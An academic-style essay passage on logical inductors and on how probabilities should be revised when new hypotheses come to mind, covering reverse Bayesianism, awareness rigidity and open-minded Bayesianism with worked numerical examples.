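
A logical inductor recomputes all its prices each day from the firm's latest orders. It has no rule like conditioning, which would take yesterday's price and today's theorem and return a new price. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, concede that this method is "not very transparent" and may hide more principled rules for revising beliefs about logic.

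### How coherence arises

The prices of incompatible sentences come to add up to 1 because some trader profits if they don't, not because anything in the MarketMaker requires it.

Suppose a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, and the market has a price for each possible output on a certain input. Let S be the sum of the three prices. One trader orders 1 − S shares of each sentence. If the prices are 50, 30 and 10 cents, S is 0.9, so the trader buys 0.1 shares of each for a total of 9 cents. Exactly one of the sentences is true, so the shares pay 10 cents and the trader gains 1 cent. If S is 1.2, it sells 0.2 shares of each, takes in 24 cents and owes 20. The general formula for its profit is

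(1 − S) − (1 − S) × S = (1 − S)²,

which is never negative. The trader doesn't need to predict what the program will print.

Once the deductive process has shown that exactly one of the three sentences is true, these trades carry no risk in any plausible world. If S were at least 10 cents away from $1 on infinitely many days, the trader would make at least a cent on each of them and exploit the market. The criterion rules this out, so S must approach $1, and it can't do so too slowly. If the error were 1/√n, falling from 10 cents on day 100 to 1 cent on day 10,000, the profits would add up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows without limit.

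This trader is somewhere on the algorithm's list. Its orders push all three prices up when their sum is too low and down when it is too high. The Budgeter never restrains this trader because it never loses, while the traders who take the other side lose in every plausible world and run out of money.

Other traders enforce the remaining laws of probability. One buys theorems priced below $1. Another makes sure that the price of "A or B" equals the price of A plus the price of B when A and B exclude each other. A third buys a sentence when its price is low and sells when it is high, so it would make unlimited profit from a price that oscillated forever. This trader must never hold more than one share, because if it kept buying more, say ten shares, then a hundred, then a thousand, it might profit every time but would risk unlimited losses. Every price therefore converges, and the final prices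 form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with all the axioms. A logical inductor is logically omniscient only in this limit, which it never reaches.

The way the market values shares partly determines the probabilities in advance, as *Market Logic I*, an essay on a related design, shows.

 

According to *Market Logic I*, an earlier draft of the algorithm had a rule that let traders exchange equal numbers of shares in A and "not A" for cash. If A cost 50 cents and "not A" cost 45, a trader could buy one share of each for 95 cents and exchange the pair for a dollar. The published version drops this rule and instead lets traders bet on every combination of sentences, valuing their shares only in worlds that obey the truth tables. In both versions, the laws of probability emerge because the designers assumed classical logic. The market extends that logic to degrees of belief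 but gives no independent reason to accept it.

### Getting ahead of the proofs

A reasoner could easily achieve coherence in the limit by giving every sentence probability 0 and changing a sentence's probability to 1 when a proof of it appears. Logical inductors do better because traders can bet on patterns before anyone has checked the individual cases.

Suppose the slow program gets slower with each input, so that the deductive process needs a day to settle the first, a month to settle the second and a century to settle the tenth. A trader can still bet on the three possible outputs for input n on day n, since the sentences are quick to write down. This is now risky, because all three sentences are false in some plausible worlds until the process rules those worlds out. To limit its losses, the trader waits for one bet to settle before placing the next. It may wait for centuries, but if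 the sum of the three prices were off from $1 by 10 cents on infinitely many of these occasions, it would still eventually make unlimited money. So the prices for input n come to sum to about $1 by day n, long before the process settles that input.

The same argument applies to theorems that are easy to write down and hard to prove. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received a stream of unproved results from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before he had proved it. For digits of pi too remote for any efficient trader to predict, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents, an answer a perfect Bayesian could not give.

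Similar arguments show that the price of a sentence the axioms don't refute converges to a value above zero, and that the inductor comes to trust its future prices more than its present ones.

### Speed, single days and the choice of topic

Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend the algorithm for practical use. If the firm traded in just ten sentences and the MarketMaker tried only prices in whole cents, there would be 101¹⁰ price lists. Checking them all at a million lists a second would take about three and a half million years. On later days, there are more sentences and prices must be finer. Garrabrant and colleagues don't state a running time, because it depends on the order in which one lists the traders and the fractions.

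Even with a faster search, no computable rule can give, for every provable sentence and every margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1. If such a rule existed, one could find out whether a sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the price is ever outside a margin after the day given for it. If the sentence is provable, the search eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, its price settles somewhere below $1, so it is eventually outside some margin after the given day. This procedure would decide provability for every sentence, which no program can do for a theory as strong as Peano arithmetic.

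The criterion constrains only a market's long-run behavior, so a market could price every sentence at zero for its first million days and still satisfy it. Ruth has to decide this April whether to prepare for a fare war. If a market that satisfies the criterion priced a fare cut at 70 cents today, the criterion alone would give her no reason to rely on that figure.

Ruth also could not direct the inductor to concentrate on her formula. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that another program might consult an inductor about which facts bear on a question before deciding where to spend its effort, but they call the idea speculative. When Ruth worked out that running the formula was worth up to $1,000 of her time, she was making a choice that the algorithm never makes. It prices whatever sentences its traders buy or sell, whether they concern her fares or the digits of pi.

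## New traders read as new hypotheses

Ruth's list of possible rivals grew when she thought of the Wrecker. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues built also grows in three ways: more traders become active, more sentences have a price above zero, and the deductive process releases more theorems. If one of these behaves like awareness, a machine that only computes can come to consider new hypotheses, and the reduction has a working example.

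The released theorems are the weakest candidate for the machine's awareness. Suppose Ruth's accountant reports that a Calculator would have charged $11 last year. His reports affect prices only through the traders and their budgets, so if no active trader has orders for that sentence, its price stays at zero. The machine has then proved a claim while giving it a probability of zero. A person can't accept a claim without having it in mind, so the released theorems can't be the machine's awareness.

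### What a trader stands for

The traders look more promising, since a new one joins every day, much as a new idea might occur to somebody. In Solomonoff's prior, each program is a complete hypothesis because it predicts everything the agent using the prior will observe. Traders do much less than that. For example, the trader that buys the cheaper of A and "not not A" will make money on sentences about Wreckers or prime numbers without containing a theory of either.

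A trader can also bet as if there were Wreckers without using the word "Wreckers". It might buy "the rival will cut in May" and "the rival will cut in June" whenever the rival gives up a profitable contract. So there is no simple match between traders and hypotheses.

The same trader can appear on the list many times, so the trader that joins on day 20 could be a copy of the one that joined on day 3. Existing traders can also introduce new topics. Trader 1 might trade one sentence on day 1 and a thousand on day 1,000, so the market could keep pricing new sentences even if no other trader joined.

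The timing also differs from Ruth's. She thought of the Wrecker because a deckhand mentioned a grudge, soon after the rival had done something she couldn't explain. Trader 20 joins on day 20, whatever the rival has done, because of its place in a list that was complete before day 1.

The algorithm comes closest to being prompted when an already active trader has a conditional rule, such as "if the rival gives up a profitable contract, start buying 'the rival is a Wrecker'". The news would set off the new trades, but the rule would already have contained the word "Wrecker". Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their inductors find new theories by brute force, going through every polynomial-time method of detecting patterns. They contrast this with Einstein, whose hard work went into inventing the theory.

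### What a price of zero means

Sentences the firm isn't trading still have a price, which is zero. Suppose that on day 5 no active trader has orders for "the rival is a Wrecker" or for "the rival is not a Wrecker". Both prices are then zero. If the traders had instead considered the Wrecker hypothesis and rejected it, the first sentence would be priced at zero and the second at $1. The two prices together can therefore distinguish a hypothesis the traders have not considered from one they reject, which is the distinction economists wanted between being unaware of an event and giving it probability zero.

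But the market makes this distinction only by breaking the laws of probability, which require the two prices to add up to $1. Anyone could take a share of each sentence for free and be sure of receiving a dollar once the matter was settled. The firm owner who had never thought of a new use for his product had no odds to offer on it, whereas the market offers odds on every sentence, including terrible odds on untouched ones.

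Two zero prices don't prove that the market has overlooked a hypothesis, either. If the only trader interested in the two sentences sells both at any price, the MarketMaker can balance its orders only by setting both prices at zero. And if the only interested trader buys "the rival is not a Wrecker" at any price and ignores the other sentence, the prices are $1 and zero. These prices look like firm disbelief in the Wrecker, although no trader has bought or sold that hypothesis.

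The zero price is a convention. The proof that suitable prices exist adjusts only the prices of sentences the firm trades, and it would still work if every other sentence were priced at 50 cents. The prices of an untraded sentence and its negation would then add up to $1, as they would if the two had been judged equally likely. So the gap in the market's awareness comes from one way of building a logical inductor, and the criterion doesn't require it.

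### A list without a vocabulary

Economists usually assume that awareness is symmetric, meaning that anyone aware of a claim is also aware of its negation. The trader that ignores "the rival is a Wrecker" shows that the market need not satisfy this assumption.

They also often assume that primitive propositions generate awareness. No nonempty belief state can meet this condition, because a belief state is finite and a single basic claim A generates infinitely many sentences, such as "not A", "A and A" and "A and A and A". The market can also price a compound sentence without pricing its parts. A trader might order shares of "the rival is a Wrecker or the harbour will close on Saturday" while nobody trades either half.

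The belief state is therefore closer to the unrestricted lists that Fagin and Halpern allowed, which can contain any sentences. It also has the same weakness. It doesn't distinguish a calculation Ruth hasn't done from an idea she hasn't had, since both would be missing because no active trader had reached them.

Fagin and Halpern's list filters knowledge the agent already has implicitly, so adding a sentence to the list can reveal part of that knowledge. The market, by contrast, has no finished set of probabilities underlying its belief state. It computes each day's prices afresh, and a trader that brings in one new sentence may change the prices of others.

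### What a latecomer can afford

A new trader also has very little money. The most that trader k can ever cost the firm is the weighted sum of its budgets b:

Σ_b b × 2^(−k−b) = 2^(1−k) dollars.

This is $1 for trader 1, 50 cents for trader 2 and 1/524,288 of a dollar, or about two ten-thousandths of a cent, for trader 20. Trader 20 would have to double its money 19 times to have as much at stake as trader 1 had at the start. If the market sold it true sentences at 50 cents each, it would have to bet nearly everything it had 19 times in a row. At 90 cents, each bet would increase its money by only about a ninth, so it would need about 125 bets.

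The effect on prices is just as small. In the market with one sentence, trader 2 lowered the price from 90 cents to 70. If it had been 20th on the list, with the same rule, it would have lowered the price by about a ten-thousandth of a cent.

Trader 20 could try to make up for its low weight by placing enormous orders. Whether this works depends on the risk. Suppose the accountant has confirmed a sentence that the market still underprices, and trader 20 orders 2²⁰ × (1 − p) shares of it (2²⁰ is about a million). These shares can't lose money in any plausible world, so the Budgeter leaves the orders unchanged. After weighting, they come to 1 − p shares. Trader 1, ordering 0.9 − p shares at a weight of one half, would have half as much influence on the price.

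A large bet on "the rival is a Wrecker", by contrast, can lose money, because the sentence is false in some plausible worlds. The Budgeter therefore cuts the bet down to what trader 20 can afford to lose, which is almost nothing. So although the algorithm admits every trader from the same list, a late trader with a safe inference can correct the price on the day it arrives, while one with a risky new hypothesis has to build up its money first.

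Ruth gave the Wrecker a probability of 0.10 as soon as she thought of it. She could do this because she judged it on its merits, including how well it explained the freight contract. The firm, by contrast, sets trader 20's stake by its position on the list, before the trader has done anything. If the list had been ordered differently, the same trader could have come first and received a dollar.

The firm also gives a trader no credit for bets it would have won before it joined. Suppose trader 20's rule would have doubled its money on each of the first 19 days. Trader 20 still starts with 1/524,288 of a dollar, although credit for those days would have raised that to one dollar, the amount trader 1 started with.

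Trader 20 can still study the old prices and use what it finds in its future bets. Garrabrant and colleagues say logical inductors solve the problem of old evidence in this weak sense. Their example is the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers knew to be irregular long before general relativity explained it. They say a strong solution would also have to explain how to generate new scientific theories.

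### Hypotheses cannot stay at zero

A major advantage of the market over conditioning is that a price can rise from zero. When Ruth's probability for the Wrecker was zero, conditioning on evidence could not raise it. In the market, the price of any sentence the axioms don't refute must eventually rise above zero and stay there.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove this with a trader that has $1 to spend. It buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. Even if it buys forever, it spends no more than $1. If the price sank to zero, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares. Since the deductive process never refutes the sentence, there would always be a plausible world in which each share was worth $1. The trader would exploit the market, so the price can't sink to zero.

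They call this property non-dogmatism. It implies that the market they construct must eventually assign a price to every unrefuted sentence, because a sentence with no assigned price counts as having a price of zero. But each day's belief state is finite, so there is no day by which the market has assigned a price to every sentence.

A further theorem, the Occam bounds, puts a floor under the final price. Let κ be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given sentence. If the axioms don't refute the sentence, its price converges to at least

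C × 2^(−κ),

where C is a positive constant that is the same for every sentence. The proof uses a series of traders. Trader m in this series buys up to m + 1 shares of any sentence priced below 2^(−κ)/(m + 1), so it spends at most 2^(−κ) on each sentence. These amounts add up to no more than $1 over all sentences. If no constant C worked, every trader in the series could make at least m dollars in some plausible world while risking only $1, and some combination of them would exploit the market.

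If the shortest program for "the rival is a Wrecker" is 40 bits long, the floor is C divided by about 1.1 trillion. This keeps the hypothesis's probability above zero, but it doesn't help Ruth choose between 0.10 and 0.02. The theorem doesn't specify C, and even if C were 1, both numbers would be far above the floor.

A hypothesis can also end up with probability zero because it needs infinitely many axioms. Suppose no existing axiom mentions a certain symbol, and each axiom of a new theory about that symbol has an independent 50 per cent chance of being true. The chance that the first 20 are all true is then about one in a million, and the chance for the whole theory is zero. In a logical inductor, by contrast, if a program can list the new axioms and they are consistent with the old ones, the final price of "the first n axioms are all true" stays above some fixed positive number however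 large n is. Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to set theory, with the membership sign as the unused symbol.

Spare symbols partly meet the objection that a chemist in 1800 had no word for electrons. An inductor with a spare symbol could give positive probability to the symbol obeying the laws that physicists later stated for electrons, as long as those laws are consistent and a program can list them. But the symbol would not be about electrons until somebody used it that way. The language also never grows, so every sentence the inductor will ever assign a probability to could already be written on the first day.

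### Revisions that the market can foresee

Market prices can also reflect some of what later traders will do before they do it. Suppose a new company opens on Ruth's route every year. Each January, the market prices "this year's newcomer will cut its fares" at 30 cents, and every June some late trader pushes the price up to 40. A trader that noticed the pattern could buy a share each January and sell it each June, making 10 cents a year, and its total profit would grow without limit. The January price therefore eventually has to be about 40 cents. The trader that notices the pattern doesn't need to know what the late traders have thought of, just as the forecaster who relied on past frequencies didn't need to have thought of floods.

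The general result is called No Expected Net Update. Take a series of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, such that an efficient program can write down the nth by day n. Let f(n) be some later day. As n grows, the gap between the two sides of this equation shrinks to zero:

price of φₙ on day n ≈ price the market expects φₙ to have on day f(n).

If the market expects a price of either 80 or 40 cents, with equal probability, today's price should be about 60. The market also trusts its later prices. Asked for the probability of a sentence on the assumption that it will later price that sentence above 95 cents, it will answer with at least about 95 per cent, even if today's price is low. (The theorem makes an exception for sentences that refer to their own future prices.)

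A related theorem implies that the market can't lag forever in pricing new hypotheses that an efficient program can generate. Suppose such a program generates an endless series of hypotheses, and the nth one reaches a price of at least 10 cents on day n or later. Then, from some point on, the market will price the nth hypothesis at about 10 cents or more by day n.

Ruth's Wrecker was one hypothesis on one occasion, not part of a series like this. The market could price it at zero on day 19 and 10 cents on day 20 without contradicting either theorem, because both describe what happens to a series in the long run.

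Where the theorems do apply, they partly replace a catch-all hypothesis. The market makes room for newcomers by holding back money for traders that have not joined yet, so it doesn't need a hypothesis such as "neither a Matcher nor a Calculator". After day n, a total of 2^(1−n) dollars remains for these traders. That is $1 after day 1, half of the firm's $2 total, but only about a fifth of a cent after day 10.

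The size of this reserve is as hard to justify as the probability of a catch-all. It halves every day whatever happens, but a person who had just had three unpleasant surprises in a row would probably want to reserve more.

### Any finite number of bad days

All these guarantees concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. In their example, a logical inductor remains one even if its beliefs on day 23 are ruined by setting every price to zero.

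To see why, suppose a trader exploits the ruined market. We can rewrite its rule to use zero, the price in the ruined market, wherever it would look up a price from day 23. From day 24, it will then place the same orders in the original market as in the ruined one, at the same prices. Its results in the two markets can differ only because of trades on or before day 23, which can make only a limited difference. So if it makes unlimited money in one market, it also does in the other.

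So if an inductor prices the Wrecker at 10 cents, one could set that price to zero for all of April, when Ruth has to decide, and the inductor would still meet the criterion.

This weakness and the market's advantage over conditioning both arise because the criterion sets no fixed rule relating tomorrow's prices to today's. The market can therefore recover from a price of zero one day, or from a temporary price of 1 on the claim that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the other four.

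### Which probability was already there

The constructed market supports much of the argument for the reduction. Its code specifies the deductive process, the order of the traders and the MarketMaker's search method. If the deductive process uses no outside data, the code determines every price on every day. Suppose "the rival is a Wrecker" first gets a price on day 20, of 8 cents. Anyone with the code and enough computing power could have worked this out before day 1. The hypothesis goes from unconsidered to considered through further computation alone, according to a rule that was there from the start.

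But the code determines a whole sequence of prices. The Wrecker's price might be zero for 19 days, 8 cents on day 20 and 30 cents on day 100, before converging to 12 cents. According to the reduction, the agent discovers the probability her prior already assigned to the new hypothesis, but it is unclear which of these prices that would be. The market's price was zero on day 1, and the change to 8 cents on day 20 doesn't show that it had been 8 cents all along.

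The limit is a better candidate, because the final prices form a coherent probability distribution over every sentence in the language. But the market never reaches these prices. They also depend on arbitrary choices, since listing the traders in a different order might change the final price of any sentence that the axioms leave open. Ruth faced the same problem with priors based on program length, where the answer depended on the programming language.

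If the market also takes in news from the harbour, the code alone no longer determines the price of the Wrecker, only what the price would be for each possible stream of news. This is more like having a method for forming opinions than already having an opinion.

### New goods and hypotheses that give advice

A looser design adds new goods as well as new traders. On day n the market has n goods, and a good can be anything with a price between zero and $1, whether or not it corresponds to a sentence. A new trader can introduce new goods. The nth trader starts with 1/2^(n+1) dollars, so the traders' starting money totals at most 50 cents, however many join. Trader 20 would again have to double its money 19 times to reach the amount trader 1 started with.

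This design handles unawareness more neatly in two respects. A good that has not yet reached the market has no price, so nobody could confuse it with one that traders consider worthless. The design also makes awareness symmetric, because anyone who can buy a good can also bet against it. To bet against one share, a trader sets aside $1 as security and owes the share's value, so the trader's position is worth $1 minus that value. If the good is "the rival is a Wrecker", that position is worth the same as a share of "the rival is not a Wrecker".

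The arrival of a new good is a better model of a new idea than the arrival of a trader, because the market may have had no name for the good the day before. This model is also worse for the reduction, because the market has no price for the good until it arrives, and the good need not have had a place in a language fixed on day 1. However, the design is only a sketch, and nobody has turned it into a full algorithm with theorems like those for logical induction.

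In 2023, Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer proposed a theory of bounded inductive rationality for agents that face one decision after another. In their theory, a hypothesis consists of a recommended action and a predicted reward. A rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose recommendations yield the high rewards predicted. For example, one hypothesis might be that Ruth will do better if she keeps $4,000 in reserve whenever a rival gives up a profitable contract.

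Ruth could test this advice and come to rely on it without ever thinking of a Wrecker. The theory therefore shows how an agent could act well when faced with a possibility she has never conceived, provided the situation recurs often enough for her to learn which advice to trust. But testing the advice means acting on it or suffering the consequences of ignoring it, and she can't test it again if the first fare war bankrupts her.

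## How old beliefs should shift when a hypothesis is added

When Ruth first thought of the Wrecker, she gave it a probability of 0.10 and reduced each of her other probabilities by 10%. She could instead have taken the whole 0.10 from the Calculator, because a company that hires deckhands and gives up a good contract might be a Wrecker she had mistaken for a Calculator. A rule from economics forbids reducing the old probabilities by different proportions in this way.

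### Keeping the ratios

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that thinking of something new should leave the ratio between the probabilities of any two old hypotheses unchanged. If A and B exclude each other and both had positive probability, the new probabilities P⁺ should satisfy

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

Suppose Ruth starts with 0.6 for the Matcher and 0.4 for the Calculator, then adds the Wrecker at 0.2. The first two share the remaining 0.8 in their old ratio of three to two, so the Matcher falls to 0.48 and the Calculator to 0.32. This rule is the reverse of conditioning, because if she later ruled out the Wrecker, conditioning would scale the other two back up to 0.6 and 0.4.

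Karni and Vierø infer probabilities from choices, so they derive the rule from conditions on what a person prefers before and after the discovery. One condition, invariant risk preferences, is that the discovery doesn't change her preferences among gambles with known odds. If Ruth prefers $40 to a coin toss for $100, she still prefers the $40 after she hears of Wreckers.

Under awareness consistency, Ruth keeps her ranking of any two bets that pay the same in all the new possibilities. Suppose she cares only about her average winnings. A ticket that pays $10 if the rival is a Matcher is worth $6 to her, and so is one that pays $15 if the rival is a Calculator. Neither ticket pays anything if the rival is a Wrecker, so she must still value them equally after thinking of Wreckers. That requires 10 × P⁺(Matcher) = 15 × P⁺(Calculator), so the two probabilities keep their old ratio of three to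 two. Karni and Vierø prove that, given the usual axioms of expected utility, people who meet both conditions always keep the ratios between the probabilities of their old hypotheses.

In this framework, a state specifies the outcome of every available act, so two acts and two possible outcomes make four states. Discovering a third outcome adds five states, as when Europeans learned that sex could lead to syphilis. Discovering a third act instead splits each of the four original states in two. A parallel condition covers this refinement, requiring the total probabilities of the old states to keep their ratios.

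Karni and Vierø also apply the rule to possibilities with probability zero. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the bowls bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but assigned zero probability to a link between them. Conditioning cannot raise a probability of zero, but Karni and Vierø let it rise and scale the others down.

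In *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, Schipper (2025) cites a 2017 experiment that failed to reject invariant risk preferences. But the subjects learned only of extra prizes in lotteries, and the ratio rule also requires awareness consistency, the more doubtful condition.

The rule doesn't determine what probability Ruth should give the Wrecker. She could give it 0.02 or 0.2 and follow the rule either way. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism is no better off, because it doesn't determine the prior. That is fair, but a Bayesian has to choose a prior only once, while Ruth has to choose another probability every time she thinks of a new hypothesis.

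### A surprise party

Steele and Stefánsson object that a new hypothesis can be relevant to the comparison between old ones. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had told him she would be working late. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair and are not just friends. Then someone points out that they might be planning a surprise birthday party for him, which he had not considered. He now thinks an affair is less likely, relative to friendship, than he did before, and this seems reasonable.

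Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 men are in Sam's position. In 20 cases the partner is having an affair with the best friend, and Sam thinks 10 of these would lead to a secret visit like the one he saw. In the other 980 the two are only friends, and he can think of an innocent reason for a secret visit in just one. Given what he saw, an affair is ten times as likely as friendship. Once he thinks of parties, he adds nine innocent visits, which makes the two equally likely.

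A defender of the rule can best reply that Sam first became aware of parties, which left the ratio unchanged, and then separately revised his opinion of the visit. Steele and Stefánsson answer that this second step would be odd, spontaneous learning, hard to justify because Sam received no further information. Judging by the numbers, the revision could be justified, since he had underestimated how often friends pay secret visits. But he corrected that estimate because he thought of parties, so the defender still has to explain why the new idea and the correction should count as separate events.

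Piermont's *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives a two-step rule for revising beliefs. The agent first extends her old probabilities to the new possibilities, keeping the old totals, and then conditions on what she has learned. In Piermont's example, a patient might have disease A, B or C, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The doctor tells him that C has two variants and that his tests rule out the second. If the patient splits C's probability evenly between the variants, he removes 1/8 and rescales the rest to 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. A is still twice as likely as B, but C is now less likely relative to both, because the evidence excluded part of it. Under this rule, the ratio between two old hypotheses can change only if the evidence excludes part of at least one of them.

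This restriction can be very weak. Suppose the filmgoer thought a thriller and a comedy equally likely, then realises that films differ in how difficult their language is. She now splits them into an easy thriller (0.45), a hard thriller (0.05), an easy comedy (0.05) and a hard comedy (0.45). If she learns that the film is easy, her probability for a thriller rises to 0.9. If the easy and hard figures were swapped, it would fall to 0.1, and both splits are consistent with her old probabilities. Piermont accepts this freedom and compares such evidence to a paradigm shift, since it bears on everything the agent had considered. The filmgoer, however, never learned that the film was easy. She already knew that the cinema's owner was simple-minded, and saw why this mattered only when she thought of language.

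His rule also keeps every zero probability at zero, so Ruth can use it for the Wrecker only if she had already given a positive probability to "neither a Matcher nor a Calculator". Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the original theory in a different way, allowing the discovery of a new outcome to rule out some old states.

### Keeping opinions conditional on the old list

Steele and Stefánsson also consider a weaker rule, which they call Awareness Rigidity. It requires a person's new probabilities, conditional on the truth lying among the possibilities she had before, to equal her old probabilities.

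Special relativity shows the difference between reverse Bayesianism and Awareness Rigidity. Suppose a physicist in 1900 thought there was a 10 per cent chance that everyone would measure the same speed of light, however fast they were moving. Then he hears of relativity, which implies that they would, and gives it a probability of 50 per cent. He still thinks the chance is 10 per cent given that one of the older theories is true. His overall probability is now 50 per cent plus a tenth of the other 50 per cent, or 55 per cent. The odds against a constant speed have fallen from nine to one to nine to eleven, which violates reverse Bayesianism but satisfies Awareness Rigidity.

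The weaker rule, Awareness Rigidity, doesn't help with the filmgoer. The language of a film only divides the possibilities she already had, so "the truth lies among the old possibilities" excludes nothing, and the rule requires her to keep all her old probabilities unchanged. Steele and Stefánsson therefore reject the rule for cases of refinement. They leave open whether a rational person could violate it when she adds a possibility outside all the old ones.

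### Why the usual arguments don't settle it

Bayesians have several arguments for conditioning, some about betting losses and others about accuracy, meaning how close a person's probabilities come to 1 for truths and 0 for falsehoods. In *How Should Your Beliefs Change When Your Awareness Grows?* (2022), Pettigrew asked whether these arguments could also show how to respond to a new idea. They all support the same response to evidence, but he found that they support different rules for awareness growth, some apparently too strong and others too weak. He concluded that rationality constrains our response to new ideas much less than our response to new evidence.

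Ruth's tickets show that a betting argument can be too strict. Before the deckhand speaks, she would pay $60 for a ticket worth $100 if the rival is a Matcher, and $40 for a ticket worth $100 if the rival is a Calculator. After giving the Wrecker a probability of 0.2, she would sell them for $48 and $32. Someone who knew she was about to have the idea could sell her both tickets and then buy them back, and she would lose $20 whatever the rival turned out to be, even though she followed reverse Bayesianism perfectly. To avoid any such loss, she would have to give the Wrecker a probability of zero.

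An accuracy argument can place too few constraints on new probabilities. Ruth can't use her old probabilities to calculate whether 0.10 or 0.02 for the Wrecker would be more accurate on average, because they include no probability for it. If she uses her new probabilities instead, then whichever numbers she has chosen will always be the most accurate on average, according to the standard measures of accuracy.

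Schipper doubts that people should keep their old probability ratios after learning that their list of hypotheses was incomplete. He shows that even slight doubt about the prior can change those ratios. Suppose a woman has 90 per cent confidence in a prior that makes two hypotheses equally likely, and 10 per cent in one that makes the first hypothesis twice as likely as the second. She acts on whichever prior she trusts most. Then a new idea splits her possibilities. She sees ten equally plausible ways to extend the first prior, so each gets 9 per cent, but only one way to extend the second, which keeps its 10 per cent. She now acts on the extended second prior, so the ratio she uses changes from 1:1 to 2:1, even though she kept the ratios within each prior.

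The jump depends on her acting on a single favourite prior. If she averaged the two priors, the first hypothesis would have a probability of about 0.52 both before and after.

### Finding out that there was something to find

A new idea can also be evidence that one had been missing something. Halpern and Piermont model this with shadow propositions, which stand in for ideas the agent doesn't yet have. Some of the states she considers possible may contain them and others may not. When she becomes aware of something, she discards the states with too few shadow propositions to accommodate it and scales up the probabilities of the rest, as in conditioning.

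They describe an agent who is confident that he has thought of everything, sees another person act strangely, and concludes that the other person is irrational. When he discovers a fact he had been unaware of, he becomes more willing to believe that the other person has good reasons. Ruth might react similarly to the abandoned freight contract. Suppose she was 90 per cent sure that she had thought of everything relevant. She was 95 per cent sure that the rival's manager was being foolish if she had thought of everything, but only 30 per cent sure if she was missing something. Her overall probability that he was being foolish was therefore 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 88.5 per cent. Thinking of the Wrecker shows her that she had been missing something, so this probability drops to 30 per cent, even before she decides how likely a Wrecker is.

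Ruth has learned a fact about the limits of her list and responded to it as she would to any other evidence. This is a good reason to let old ratios change, and it doesn't depend on unfinished calculation.

The model still doesn't determine what probability she should give the Wrecker. A state may contain two shadow propositions, one true and one false, and she has to decide which stood for the new idea. Halpern and Piermont let her divide the state's probability between the two interpretations however she likes. If she had been certain that nothing was missing, they place no constraint on her new beliefs.

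### Drawing on the catch-all

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, keep the ratio rule and combine it with a catch-all. They imagine a food inspector who tests a restaurant's dishes for salmonella. She assumes that 1 per cent of dishes are infected if the kitchen takes the required precautions and 20 per cent if it doesn't. All five of her tests come back positive. She then considers, for the first time, that her test strips might be contaminated, which would make every test positive.

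She orders no more dishes, because the five results already support the new hypothesis strongly. Ordinary conditioning can't represent this, because the new hypothesis had no probability for the results to raise.

Wenmackers and Romeijn call their approach open-minded Bayesianism. In its most developed version, the inspector normally reasons as if one of her listed hypotheses were true. When she thinks of another, she takes a prior for it out of the catch-all and recalculates everything from the start with the new hypothesis included.

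Suppose she first thought the two kinds of kitchen equally likely, and now gives contaminated strips a prior of 0.01, which leaves 0.495 for each kind of kitchen. Five positive tests had a probability of 0.00032 in a careless kitchen and one in ten billion in a careful one, but they were certain if the strips were contaminated. She multiplies each prior by the matching probability. Contaminated strips get 0.01 and the careless kitchen gets about 0.00016, so she is now 98 per cent sure that the strips are contaminated. A careless kitchen is still 3.2 million times as likely as a careful one.

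Old hypotheses can even keep their exact probabilities when a catch-all hypothesis has a known probability. In Schipper's example, someone drawing balls from an urn reserves a probability of 1/4 for colours not yet seen. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) identifies a condition on preferences that is equivalent to keeping the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities in this kind of sampling.

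### Newcomers that fit the past too well

If an ordinary Bayesian gives the true hypothesis any positive prior, then with probability 1 her predictions will eventually match those of the true hypothesis. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) proves that an open-minded Bayesian can lose this guarantee, even after she has added the true hypothesis to her list.

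Hypotheses tailored to past results cause the trouble. Suppose the agent is watching tosses of a fair coin and gives "the coin is fair" a prior of 0.5. After ten tosses, someone proposes that those ten results were bound to happen and that the next toss has a 0.9 chance of heads. The agent gives this hypothesis a prior of 0.01. But a fair coin had a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing those results, so when she recalculates, she gives the new hypothesis a probability of 0.95 and expects heads on the next toss with a probability of 0.88.

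After ten more tosses, someone can propose another hypothesis that fits all twenty results, and it will dominate in the same way even if its prior is only 0.005. If this goes on forever, her predictions never settle at one half. The catch-all limits the total prior she can give to new hypotheses, but a perfect fit to enough past tosses makes up for any prior, however small. Sterkenburg and de Heide also note that the catch-all sets this limit only if its prior has a definite value, whereas Wenmackers and Romeijn were willing to leave that prior as an unspecified symbol.

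The guarantee still holds if there is a limit on how many new hypotheses can be added, because after the last one the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. Real scientists also seldom add hypotheses while the current ones are doing well. Sterkenburg and de Heide acknowledge this, but they want a guarantee that doesn't depend on knowing when to stop adding hypotheses.

Sterkenburg and de Heide repair the method by treating each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the agent herself did. A new hypothesis then gains nothing from fitting old results, and its prior must still come from a limited reserve. In the coin example, the agent initially gives the first new hypothesis a probability of only about 2 per cent, and gives heads a probability of about 0.51. As the reserve shrinks, later hypotheses can distort her predictions less and less. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove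 that, once someone has proposed the true hypothesis, her predictions of the next result will converge on the right ones with probability 1. They conjecture that the same holds for her predictions about the whole future.

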